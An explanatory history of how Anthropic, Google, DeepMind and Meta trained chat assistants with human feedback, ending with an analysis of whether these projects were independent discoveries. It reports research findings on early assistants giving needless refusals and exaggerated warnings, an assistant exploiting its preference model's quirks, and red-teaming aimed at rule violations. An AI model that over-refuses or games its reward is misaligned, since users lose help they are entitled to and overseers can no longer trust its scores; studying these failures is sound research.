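Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They vetted the most prolific workers by reading their conversations, but didn't check how often those workers chose the same response as a researcher would. They hoped that a large and varied set of comparisons would be as good a use of money as a smaller, more carefully checked one. When they later measured how often researchers and workers agreed, the figure was only about 63 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in OpenAI's summarization project.

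Anthropic then trained the context-distilled model with PPO, as OpenAI did, but used no written demonstrations and only a tiny KL penalty. Its largest preference model had 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion at OpenAI. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have dropped it.

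For the reinforcement learning stage, Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations. They generated another 369,000 by giving a large language model about ten good examples at a time. The assistant learned about equally fast from both kinds. These prompts took the place of the customor requests OpenAI had used at this stage, the one resource that other laboratories could not easily buy. It is unclear how good a substitute they were, because Bai and colleagues never had people compare their assistant directly with InstructGPT. They did publish its answers to some of the InstructGPT prompts. To avoid picking flattering answers, they generated 17 for each prompt and printed the one their preference model ranked in the middle.

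### When refusing is the safest answer

A preference model trained only on the helpfulness data did far worse than chance (50%) at identifying the less harmful response, as did one trained only on the harmlessness data at identifying the more helpful response. Each model had learned to prefer responses that tended to be wrong for the other task, because the two goals can conflict. For example, the most useful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is usually also the most harmful.

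Mixing the two kinds of data solved much of this, especially for large models. When Bai and colleagues gave mistakes on the harmlessness data ten times their usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent for the smallest preference model, which had 13 million parameters, and by 1.5 per cent for the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, so they can apply a different standard to each.

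The problem returned in another form during reinforcement learning, when many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Training had favoured harmlessness too much over helpfulness, because refusing earns a good harmlessness score and is easier to learn than answering helpfully.

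The researchers attributed the problem to their own instructions. Workers in the red-teaming project always chose the more harmful response, so each conversation moved further towards harm and the data contained few examples of how to handle it well. The researchers wanted the assistant to behave like a "hostage negotiator", who explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the person out of it. They reduced the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in training, and advised others to have workers choose the best response. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with judgements by an AI that followed a short list of written principles, but kept the human labels for helpfulness.

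### New models every week

Bai and colleagues tested how long RLHF can run before a preference model's scores stop being reliable. They split their comparisons into halves, trained a preference model on each, then used one to train an assistant and the other to check it. The two models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave the assistant higher scores than the other did, a sign that the assistant was exploiting that model's quirks. Large preference models were harder to exploit than small ones.

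Anthropic's researchers tried to fix this with fresh data. For about five weeks, they had workers talk to the best current assistants. Roughly once a week, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new preference models and assistants from scratch, a process they called online training. The later responses were better and harder to tell apart. The final preference model predicted workers' choices 74 per cent of the time for responses from the original distilled model, but only 67 per cent for those from the weekly assistants.

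The weekly data also made the dataset larger, so the improvement could have come from quantity alone. Bai and colleagues therefore trained one assistant on about 44,000 of the original helpfulness comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of all three sources. Workers clearly preferred the second. OpenAI had also collected rankings of its improved models' answers, but to a lesser extent. The experiment is good evidence that this step helps, and later developers could copy it.

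### Reward and distance from the starting model

For much of each training run, the preference model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the assistant and its starting version. Doubling the gain in score therefore required about four times the divergence.

The reason is easiest to see with only two possible responses. Suppose the starting model writes each half the time, and the preference model gives one a score of 1 and the other 0. Training raises the probability of the better response to 1/2 + δ, so the average score also rises by δ. For small δ, the KL divergence is about 2δ². This gives:

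gain in score ≈ √(KL / 2)

Doubling δ from 0.05 to 0.1 roughly quadruples the KL divergence, from about 0.005 to about 0.02. With any number of responses, the average score near the starting point changes in proportion to the change in probabilities, while the KL divergence changes in proportion to the square of that change.

This argument only covers small changes. Since the pattern lasted for much of training, Bai and colleagues inferred that most of RLHF stays within that range. They conjectured that such training makes some of a model's existing behaviour more frequent, and that a departure from the pattern might indicate new skills. OpenAI had made a similar guess when it described InstructGPT's training as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had. A rough comparison also supports this view. When the distilled model wrote 64 responses and a preference model picked the best, the result was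 as good as the final RLHF assistants' responses, or nearly so.

### Benchmarks, writers and honesty

Bai and colleagues used seven standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA, to test how RLHF affected the models' other abilities. Without examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average score of small models and raised that of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The researchers put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA. With examples in the prompt, they scored about the same as before RLHF. Small models may have done worse partly because nearly all the human comparisons were of responses by 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference model had seen few responses like those of small models.

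OpenAI's largest model, by contrast, lost ability in RLHF until the team mixed in pretraining text, but the two groups mostly ran different tests. InstructGPT's biggest losses were in reading comprehension and translation. Anthropic's seven benchmarks included no translation test and neither of the reading tests on which OpenAI reported losses. On HellaSwag, the only benchmark that allows a rough comparison, PPO without pretraining text lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model, while Anthropic's large models improved.

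RLHF also made the largest models modestly better at programming, even though the human comparisons contained very little code. The company's prompt, with a couple of coding examples in it, did slightly better than RLHF.

Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose ideal replies, and its workers preferred the RLHF assistant's replies to the writers' about 57 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues advised caution because many of the writers' questions were easy. When they themselves asked the assistant whether five is greater than seven, it incorrectly answered yes.

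The clearest weakness was honesty. On a set of response pairs that Anthropic's researchers had written to test the HHH criteria, the preference model chose the better response 86 per cent of the time. Its worst mistakes were all cases where it preferred a fluent but false response to an honest one. When someone asked how US presidential elections work, for example, it strongly favoured an explanation with wrong numbers of electors over a response that admitted to not knowing. Workers also often chose responses with web addresses that didn't work. People can only reward accuracy that they check, so Bai and colleagues doubted that human feedback was the best way to make a model honest.

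### Risks that Anthropic named

In 2021, Askell and colleagues listed several risks of their work. Alignment methods work for any set of values, so someone could use them to build systems for misinformation, censorship or oppression. People might also treat progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness. The comparisons of how different training methods improve with model size could help others build more capable AI with no regard for safety. They published the comparisons anyway, because they thought that making AI systems safe requires understanding how those systems work.

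By April 2022 there was more evidence for the first of these risks. Workers found it far easier to get harmful responses from the assistant trained only for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues noted that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can reverse the sign of the reward and train a harmful one. They still argued that alignment data should be public and separate from companies' commercial data, since secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check safety research. Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons with the paper but did not release the assistant that year.

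## How did Google and DeepMind build LaMDA and Sparrow?

Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow can both look up facts during a conversation, but their developers used human judgement in different ways. Google trained LaMDA to rate its own draft replies as people would and to send the best one, with no reinforcement learning. DeepMind trained Sparrow with RLHF, and added 23 written rules and a second reward model that checks whether a reply breaks them.

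### Meena and the trouble with safe answers

LaMDA's predecessor at Google was Meena, a chatbot with about 3 billion parameters that Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. To measure its quality, they had people judge whether each reply was sensible and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone writes "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is sensible but not specific, because it would fit many other remarks. Across the chatbots in the study, sensibleness accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in how human-like they seemed, and specificity for 89 per cent.

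Measuring only sensibleness would have rewarded dull replies. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70 per cent for sensibleness, more than some large dialogue models.

Google's earlier chatbot, Meena, learned only from existing conversations. It generated several candidate replies and chose the most probable one, so Google used human ratings only to evaluate it. With LaMDA, Google began to train on such ratings as well.

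### How LaMDA judges its own drafts

Thoppilan and colleagues started from a base model about 50 times the size of Meena, which Google also used for FLAN. Half of its pretraining data was conversation from public forums. Workers then chatted with the model, and Google collected further judgements of its replies for three purposes:

| Purpose | Conversations | What the workers did |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6,400 | Five workers rated each reply as sensible, specific and interesting, and at least three had to say yes |
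| Safety | 8,000 | Three workers checked each reply against a list of safety rules, and at least two had to find no violation of each rule |
| Groundedness (factual claims that known sources support) | 4,000 | Workers looked up the model's claims and rewrote its replies |
| Groundedness | 1,000 | Workers marked the model's own searches and rewrites as correct or incorrect |

Thoppilan and colleagues report 121,000 turns in the quality conversations in one place and 61,000 in another. The smaller figure probably counts only the model's replies.

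These workers rated one reply at a time with a yes or no, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's workers compared several. When two replies are both rated sensible, the ratings don't show which is better. But a model trained to predict the ratings estimates each reply's probability of getting a yes, and those probabilities can be used to rank the replies.

Google turned the ratings into text so that one model could both write and judge. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0. The model learned to predict the final digit. When LaMDA answers a user, it drafts several replies, discards any whose predicted safety is below a threshold, and ranks the rest by this formula:

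score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a dull draft has probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.05 of being sensible, specific and interesting, and a livelier one has 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3. The dull draft scores 3.10 and the livelier one 3.65, so LaMDA sends the livelier one. Sensibleness counts three times as much as each of the other qualities, which helps keep LaMDA from choosing drafts that are interesting but make little sense. A draft with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 would score 3.30, less than the livelier draft.

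Google also used these predictions to select training data. LaMDA scored 2.5 million turns of conversation from the pretraining data, and Google kept about 800,000 that the model rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting. Google then fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate them, so a modest number of ratings affected what LaMDA wrote as well as which draft it sent.

### Checking a draft against a search

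LaMDA could use a calculator, a translator and a search system. It learned to use them by imitating workers who had looked up claims and corrected replies.

In one conversation, a user asked LaMDA for its opinion of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The first draft praised her work and added that she had inspired the painter Miró. This is very unlikely, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA then searched for the two names together. The first result mentioned only that she had come to art late in life. LaMDA repeated the search and got a second passage from the same source, which mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The reply shown to the user left out Miró, mentioned the flower arrangement and included a link.

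The table shows how much each stage of training added. The scores are percentages of replies, and the groundedness score covers only replies that make claims about the outside world.

| Measure | Base model, 137B | After quality and safety training, 137B | Full LaMDA, 137B | Full LaMDA, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 81.8 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 | 23.4 |
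| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Grounded | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 | 53.0 |

Fine-tuning cut LaMDA's unsafe replies from 12 per cent to about 5 per cent on a test made from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. Increasing size alone helped much less, as the 2-billion-parameter base model was safe 84.8 per cent of the time, only 3 points below the 137-billion-parameter one. After fine-tuning, the small model beat the large base model on every reported measure except groundedness, which depends more on how much a model has memorised. OpenAI's smallest InstructGPT likewise beat GPT-3.

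Fine-tuning the largest LaMDA model used 64 chips for 36 hours, only about 0.16 per cent of the chip-hours used for pretraining.

Groundedness remained a weakness. When a user asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon, LaMDA correctly replied that there was no evidence he ever had, but a few messages later it wrote that he had brought back moon rocks.

LaMDA was also not quite an assistant. Its quality ratings measured how well it conversed, and Google measured helpfulness only when the model played one of two roles. When it played Mount Everest and answered questions about itself, LaMDA gave helpful replies 65 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the base model. When it recommended music, its replies were helpful 57 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the base model. A single greeting set up the Everest role, so the model could probably have taken on many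 others. Google had shown that ratings, filtering and imitation could greatly improve a chatbot, but not that they could make it good at carrying out the wide range of requests OpenAI's customers sent.

### GopherCite and the value of a quotation

DeepMind's GopherCite, from March 2022, answers single questions. Each answer comes with a quotation from a web page, because people find it hard to judge a factual answer if they have to research it themselves. Menick and colleagues passed each question to Google Search and gave the results to Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, which wrote an answer followed by a quotation. Once the model began a quotation, the software let it write only text that appeared word for word in the source.

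DeepMind prompted Gopher with a few examples to generate tens of thousands of answers, whereas OpenAI had paid people to write example answers for WebGPT. Contractors picked out Gopher's good answers, and about 5,000 of these made up the first training set. The contractors then compared pairs of answers, producing 33,242 rated pairs to train a reward model. DeepMind used only contractors whose choices matched the researchers' on at least 85 per cent of a test set.

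Contractors also judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). Menick and colleagues trained the language model against the reward model with reinforcement learning, and also used the reward model to pick the best of many answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both plausible and supported.

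| Questions | Model | One answer | Best of many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Supervised | 50 | 80 |
| Short factual questions | With reinforcement learning | 61 | 75 |
| Questions asking for an explanation | Supervised | 36 | 58 |
| Questions asking for an explanation | With reinforcement learning | 46 | 67 |

"Many" means 64 answers, except in the last row, where it means 16. Reinforcement learning added about 10 points when the model wrote a single answer. Picking the best of 64 answers from the supervised model added 20 to 30. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning still helped when combined with picking, because the score was lower on one set of questions and higher on the other. Each set had only about 120 questions, so the margins of error are 6 to 8 points. WebGPT had also done best by choosing among answers. However, this method requires the model to write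 dozens of answers for every one that a user sees, while reinforcement learning requires no extra computation after training.

The reward model also let GopherCite reply "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted only 70 per cent of the questions, more than 90 per cent of its short answers and more than 80 per cent of its explanations were plausible and supported.

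GopherCite did no better than before on TruthfulQA. An accurate quotation can support a false answer, because web pages repeat the misconceptions that the test asks about, and some describe fictional worlds.

### Sparrow's 23 rules

Sparrow followed in September 2022. It extended GopherCite's method to whole conversations and used Chinchilla, a newer base model that was a quarter of Gopher's size. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI, was one of the project's three supervisors.

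Glaese and colleagues split good behaviour into 23 short rules. Some concern harms, such as making threats or using stereotypes. Others forbid Sparrow from pretending to have a body, claiming to have sent an email, or giving specific legal advice. Four cover basic helpfulness, such as staying on topic. DeepMind's researchers drew on published work on harmful language and advice from an in-house legal expert to write the rules, and said the list would need a lot of work before real use.

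Google had also asked workers about individual safety rules for LaMDA, but combined the answers into a single safety score. DeepMind kept the rules separate. It asked each participant to try to get Sparrow to break one specific rule during a conversation, then report whether Sparrow had broken it. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations.

To find out whether separate rules were worth the trouble, the researchers had about half the participants in one experiment attack a specific rule and the rest attack a general rule against harmful statements. There were three advantages:

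- People found more violations of a rule when they were aiming at it. Few thought of asking for financial advice unless that was their assigned rule, even though the general instructions listed it as an example.
- Raters agreed more about violations of specific rules. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one.
- A model trained on the separate rules was better at spotting bad conversations. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a model trained only to label conversations safe or unsafe.

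The general rule was still useful because at least 19 of the 566 conversations aimed at it revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered.

The model that checks Sparrow's compliance with the rules is itself a fine-tuned copy of Chinchilla. It takes a conversation and the text of one rule, then predicts "Yes" or "No" for whether Sparrow followed that rule. Because the rule is part of the prompt, one model can check all 23 rules. Training the model this way is a form of instruction tuning, and Glaese and colleagues cite FLAN as a precedent.

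To train a preference model for general quality, DeepMind had raters choose the best of several replies, usually four, two with search evidence and two without. It collected about 50,000 of these comparisons and reused 23,000 from GopherCite.

### From eight candidates to one reply

One user was asking Sparrow about the International Space Station and followed up with "What do they do up there?" The software handles a message like this in five steps:

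1. Sparrow writes four replies directly, without searching.
2. It writes two search queries. These have to make sense outside the conversation, so Sparrow must work out that "they" means the astronauts.
3. Google Search returns two results for each query, and the software cuts a passage of up to 500 characters from each page.
4. Sparrow writes one reply for each of the four passages, which makes eight candidates in all.
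5. The preference model and the rule model score the candidates, and the user sees the one with the highest combined score. If it came from a search, the passage appears beside it.

The combined score is:

score = σ(r − r̄) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

r is the preference model's score for the candidate, r̄ is the model's average score, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The first factor is therefore the estimated chance that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. Each p is the estimated probability that Sparrow has followed one of the n rules, and the second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

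The geometric mean makes the rules less strict than they look. If a reply almost certainly breaks one rule, with a p of 0.01, and certainly follows the other 22, the second factor is 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82, which lowers the reply's score by only 18 per cent. If its preference score is 2 points above average, its total is 0.88 × 0.82, or 0.72. A harmless reply 1 point above average scores slightly more, at 0.73, so Sparrow would send that one. But if the rule-breaking reply were 3 points above average, it would score 0.78 and Sparrow would send it instead.

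The same procedure decides whether Sparrow shows evidence. About 90 per cent of the time, its choice matched the raters' view of whether a reply needed evidence, although it had learned this only from which replies they preferred.

### Training by talking to itself

DeepMind also used the preference and rule models to compute the reward for reinforcement learning. Each reply's reward was its preference score plus its average rule score, minus a small penalty for length. Training included the usual KL penalty and used the older A2C algorithm rather than PPO.

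Anthropic had trained its assistant on single replies to existing conversations. Sparrow generated both the user's messages and its own, so training could continue from one of its replies into a longer conversation of up to 12 messages. Some conversations began with questions from a public dataset or with parts of real conversations, including attempts to make Sparrow break a rule. Others began with provocative questions that Chinchilla had generated from prompts such as a request for a list of medical questions to ask an AI.

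When DeepMind trained a version of Sparrow only on the preference score, people liked its replies much more than the prompted model's, but it broke rules more often. Adding either the rule scores or the provocative conversations reduced violations, and adding both worked best. Anthropic had found the same tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### How well Sparrow did

Raters preferred Sparrow's replies to those of a Chinchilla model given only a prompt. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a prompted Chinchilla that always searched. As with GopherCite, much of the gain came from selecting among candidate replies. The prompted model reached 71 per cent when its reply was selected from eight, and a supervised model reached 76 per cent, which is within the margin of error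 of Sparrow's result.

Some of the researchers also checked 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model that did not search. They judged 63 per cent of Sparrow's factual replies to be entirely true, compared with 44 per cent for the prompted model. They judged around 80 per cent of Sparrow's factual replies to be at least mostly true.

Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. The prompted Chinchilla broke rules clearly more often overall, though Glaese and colleagues plot its rate without giving a figure. Sparrow was no better than Chinchilla at avoiding stereotypes, subtle prejudice, insults, or giving medical and legal advice. DeepMind had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect the raters' well-being. Search also made some failures more convincing, because Sparrow could often find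 a web page that supported its medical advice. Many raters who compared replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly rewarded violations.

Training did not measurably lower Sparrow's scores on MMLU or TruthfulQA, but it did increase stereotype bias. The researchers scored this bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no lean towards or away from stereotypes. One test used questions about people from different social groups. On the questions that the given text didn't settle, where the right answer was "I don't know", the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. On a separate test about gender and occupations, it rose from 0.06 to 0.10.

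Sparrow's bias score on the unsettled questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after training, mostly because it answered more often when it should have declined. The share it correctly declined fell from 87 to 65 per cent, so the share it answered rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The bias score is the share answered multiplied by how far those answers lean towards stereotypes. Dividing each score by the share answered gives a lean of about 0.38 before training and about 0.29 after it. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the answers themselves did not become more stereotyped. Raters may have preferred definite replies, which would teach a model to guess.

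Rules of this kind can't easily prevent bias that appears only across many conversations, because a rater checks one conversation at a time. For example, a chatbot might never insult women scientists but still rarely mention them when users ask about notable scientists.

DeepMind's longer-term reason for building a dialogue system was to help people judge AI outputs. Its 2018 plan for reward modeling had proposed that AI systems give this help, and the Sparrow team expected it to take the form of conversation. The team illustrated the need with an example from its own work. A user asked Sparrow to help find a boyfriend who was kind, like Sparrow, and it replied that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed that the reply was good. A third then noticed that the reply seemed to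 give Sparrow a gender. The exchange was harmless, but it took several experts to judge it, which suggests that a single rater would miss a good deal.

### BlenderBot 3 and feedback from the public

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website that any adult in the United States could use (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Meta also released the model and its data, while Google, cautious about release, had published neither for LaMDA. Meta planned to improve BlenderBot 3 with feedback from the public. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down, say what was wrong with it, and suggest something better.

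BlenderBot 3 works in steps, such as deciding whether to search, writing a query and picking out a useful fact, so people can correct the step that failed as well as the final reply. Meta's researchers first tested different kinds of feedback with paid workers and two smaller chatbots. The table shows the percentage of replies that human judges rated good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
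|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Comments in the worker's own words | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Thumbs up or down, to choose among replies | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Thumbs up or down, with DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Better final replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Corrections and thumbs, with DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

DIRECTOR gives a language model a second output, which estimates at each token whether the text is turning into something people dislike. The model combines this estimate with the usual probabilities to choose the next token. All the methods in the table helped, and none used reinforcement learning. Corrections to the failed step worked better than any other single kind of feedback, but they take more effort than a click, so the results don't show which kind helps most for the effort it takes.

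The version Meta put online was trained on the paid workers' corrections but did not yet use DIRECTOR or anything the public had said. Judges rated 64.8 per cent of its replies as good, compared with 43.0 per cent for its base model with a few examples in the prompt.

When a model learns from the public, some people give it false feedback on purpose. In a simulation where half the users did this, the error rate on a safety test rose from 4 to 31 per cent. Judging each user by all of their messages, as well as judging each message separately, reduced it to 12 per cent. Removing all of the malicious users, and only them, would have reduced it to 8 per cent.

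## How independent were the projects of one another?

Five organisations reached similar methods in about a year, which suggests that chat assistants would have been developed even if one of the five had done nothing. This evidence is weaker if the five did not work separately, and there were several links between them. Jan Leike, who co-led InstructGPT at OpenAI, had earlier worked on preference learning at DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped supervise Sparrow. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and BigScience built T0 from a model that Google had released publicly.

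### Simultaneous discovery as a sign of inevitability

Scholars have long taken simultaneous discovery as evidence that no single discoverer matters much. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made separately at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. In a well-known case, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone at the US patent office on the same day.

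The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when enough knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He had gone further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, where he called all discoveries "in principle multiples", including those that only one person is known to have made. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other scientists later made them again.

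Merton thought a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of less talented scientists, so without that person, several others would make the same discoveries later. His theory therefore allows for a delay when an individual is absent, but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, suggested several reasons why different inventors come up with the same thing at about the same time. They may be responding to the same demand, taking the next small step from the same earlier work, or taking advantage of the sudden disappearance of an obstacle they all faced. If batteries became much cheaper and longer-lasting, for instance, several inventors would soon build portable versions of devices that had needed a power socket. GPT-3 had a similar effect on researchers who wanted a model that could follow instructions.

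### Problems with the argument

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks at studies that start from all the work in a field, because a list of matching discoveries doesn't show how common matches are. Structural biologists register almost every protein structure before they publish it, and in 2.9 per cent of cases separate teams were working on the same or closely related proteins. A 1966 survey of almost 2,000 scientists implies that rivals beat researchers to about 2.5 per cent of their projects. For US patents, the share of inventions that two groups claimed at once was at most 0.02 per cent.

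Clancy then asked how long it would take for someone else to have the same idea. If the chance is 3 per cent a year, the probability that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. But ideas that look important in advance attract more people. If that raises the chance to 10 per cent a year, the probability of a 20-year wait falls to 12 per cent. The ideas most likely to be delayed are those whose importance nobody can see until later.

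Merton himself pointed out that the lists leave out failures. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many people tried and gave up, so they can't tell how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely. He warned that if funders paid for only one or two attempts, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

It can also be unclear whether people discovered the same thing. The historian Thomas Kuhn, quoted in Whitty's *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), doubted that they had in the case of the conservation of energy, a famous example of multiple discovery. He thought different people had quickly produced different pieces of what later became one theory. A similar doubt applies to FLAN and Sparrow, which are the same discovery only under a broad description, such as fine-tuning a language model to do what people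 ask.

People who make the same discovery may not have made it independently. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested this statistically in *Is Science Inevitable?* If many people each had a small, separate chance of making a given discovery, the number of discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of one discoverer, six or more people would make the same discovery only about 0.06 per cent of the time. In four datasets, including Merton's collection of 264 cases, Li and colleagues found far more large groups of people making the same discovery than this distribution predicts. They concluded that multiple discoveries are not independent, but still thought breakthroughs were inevitable.

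Large groups of solvers can also form without any contact between them, because some problems are more popular than others. Suppose nine problems in ten attract 0.5 solvers on average, and the tenth attracts 5.5. The overall average is still one, but groups of six or more are about 80 times as common as they would be if all problems were equally popular. The statistics therefore rule out Merton's simple model, but they don't show how much the solvers influenced one another.

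Such influence is easy to overlook, as one of Li and colleagues' own examples shows. They say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix in 1953 independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, although Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin and Gosling's work before he and Crick finished their model.

According to Clancy, when the First World War cut contact between scientists on opposing sides, the share of citations that went to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. If shared knowledge were enough to produce the same discoveries, the two sides should have kept working on similar topics for longer. Different wartime needs may explain some of the drift, but contact is probably one reason peacetime scientists make the same discoveries at the same time, and the AI laboratories of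 2021 were in close contact.

### Why three projects can count as one

In 1936 and 1937, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately extended a result that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931. Either man's version would have existed without the other's, but both would have had to wait without Gödel's paper.

Suppose three laboratories release similar assistants in March, April and June, all using a method from one earlier paper. Without the March laboratory, assistants would arrive one month later, and without the April laboratory as well, three months later. Without the earlier paper, none of the three could start until another group wrote an equivalent one. If that took three more years, assistants would arrive about three years later, however many laboratories were waiting to use the method.

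If three laboratories each have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding by June, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. But if all three succeed when an earlier paper exists and fail when it doesn't, and that paper had a 50 per cent chance of existing, each laboratory still has a 50 per cent chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is then also 50 per cent, the same as with a single laboratory.

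Projects can also produce results at about the same time because they are responding to the same event. Suppose ten groups each need 9 to 15 months to build an instruction-following model after they first see GPT-3. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, so their results would appear between February and August 2021. If OpenAI had published GPT-3 two years later, the results would have been just as close together, between February and August 2023. The clustering shows that many groups were ready to respond to GPT-3, but not that GPT-3 had to appear in 2020.

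Whitty found the same pattern in mathematics and called the trigger an "unlocking idea". Three independent proofs of a theorem about algebraic structures called Moufang loops appeared around 2003, and all three used a 70-page classification from 1987. He also suggested that very complicated methods make simultaneous discovery less likely, because only a few people can use them and they tend to coordinate. Both ideas fit the language model projects. After GPT-3, many groups had a reason to work on instructions, but only a few organisations could train a model of that size, and their researchers often knew one another.

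GPT-3 explains why so many groups took up instruction tuning and preference-based fine-tuning when they did. OpenAI's first instruction-following model came 8 months after the GPT-3 paper, Natural Instructions 11 months after, FLAN 16, T0 17, InstructGPT 20 and Sparrow 28. But GPT-3 can't be the source of all the ideas, since OpenAI's preference work on GPT-2 and the multi-task model decaNLP came before it.

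### Using the gap as a measure of delay

The time between a project and the next independent one is a rough estimate of how much later the method would have appeared without the first project. For FLAN and T0, that time was a month.

The gap can be too short if the second team learned from the first or hurried to publish because of it, and too long if other teams gave up when they saw they had been beaten. Clancy notes that rediscovery is hard to study because the people best placed to repeat a discovery soon hear about it and stop. Publication can also lag well behind the work, as it did with InstructGPT.

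One short gap between projects is also weak evidence of how crowded a field is. If projects arrive at random and at a steady rate, a one-month gap is compatible, at the 90 per cent confidence level, with an average gap of anything from ten days to more than a year and a half. Several short gaps are much stronger evidence. For a replacement to have an even chance of appearing within six months, its chance of appearing within a year must be 75 per cent, at least 25 times the rate that Clancy found for ordinary papers.

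### Citation, contact and dependence

Complete independence is rare. Whitty's best example is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence useful for adding up powers. Takakazu Seki's account appeared in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713, apparently without contact between them. At the other extreme, the discoverers of a result called Wedderburn's little theorem were all at the same institution at the time.

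The AI projects fall between these extremes, and three kinds of link connect them. A citation shows only that the people who wrote one paper knew of another by the time they finished writing. Contact means people on one project knew about another's methods or results while they were still working on their own. Dependence means one project could not have happened about when it did without the other.

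The FLAN and T0 papers cite each other, but the citations don't show that either project depended on the other. FLAN came out first, so Google's team must have added the citation of T0 in a revision. BigScience did respond to FLAN, by testing Google's suggestion that instructions are redundant for some tasks. But its 36 volunteers can hardly have written 2,073 templates in the roughly six weeks between the two papers, let alone trained a model on them. T0 must have been well under way when FLAN appeared, so it didn't depend on Google's result.

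The table lists the most important links, including those between the preference-based projects.

| What they shared | Where it came from | Where it went | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference method of Christiano and colleagues (2017) | OpenAI and DeepMind | InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant, GopherCite, Sparrow | Dependence |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and preferences | GopherCite and Sparrow | Contact, possibly dependence |
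| Jan Leike | DeepMind's work on reward modeling | InstructGPT | Contact |
| Dario Amodei and Tom Brown | The 2017 paper, OpenAI's GPT-2 work and GPT-3 | Both Anthropic papers | Dependence |
| Amanda Askell | OpenAI | InstructGPT and both Anthropic papers | Contact |
| "Helpful, honest and harmless" | Anthropic | InstructGPT | Contact |
| The KL penalty | Jaques and colleagues at MIT | OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | Contact |
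| PPO | OpenAI | InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant | Contact, since Sparrow used another algorithm |
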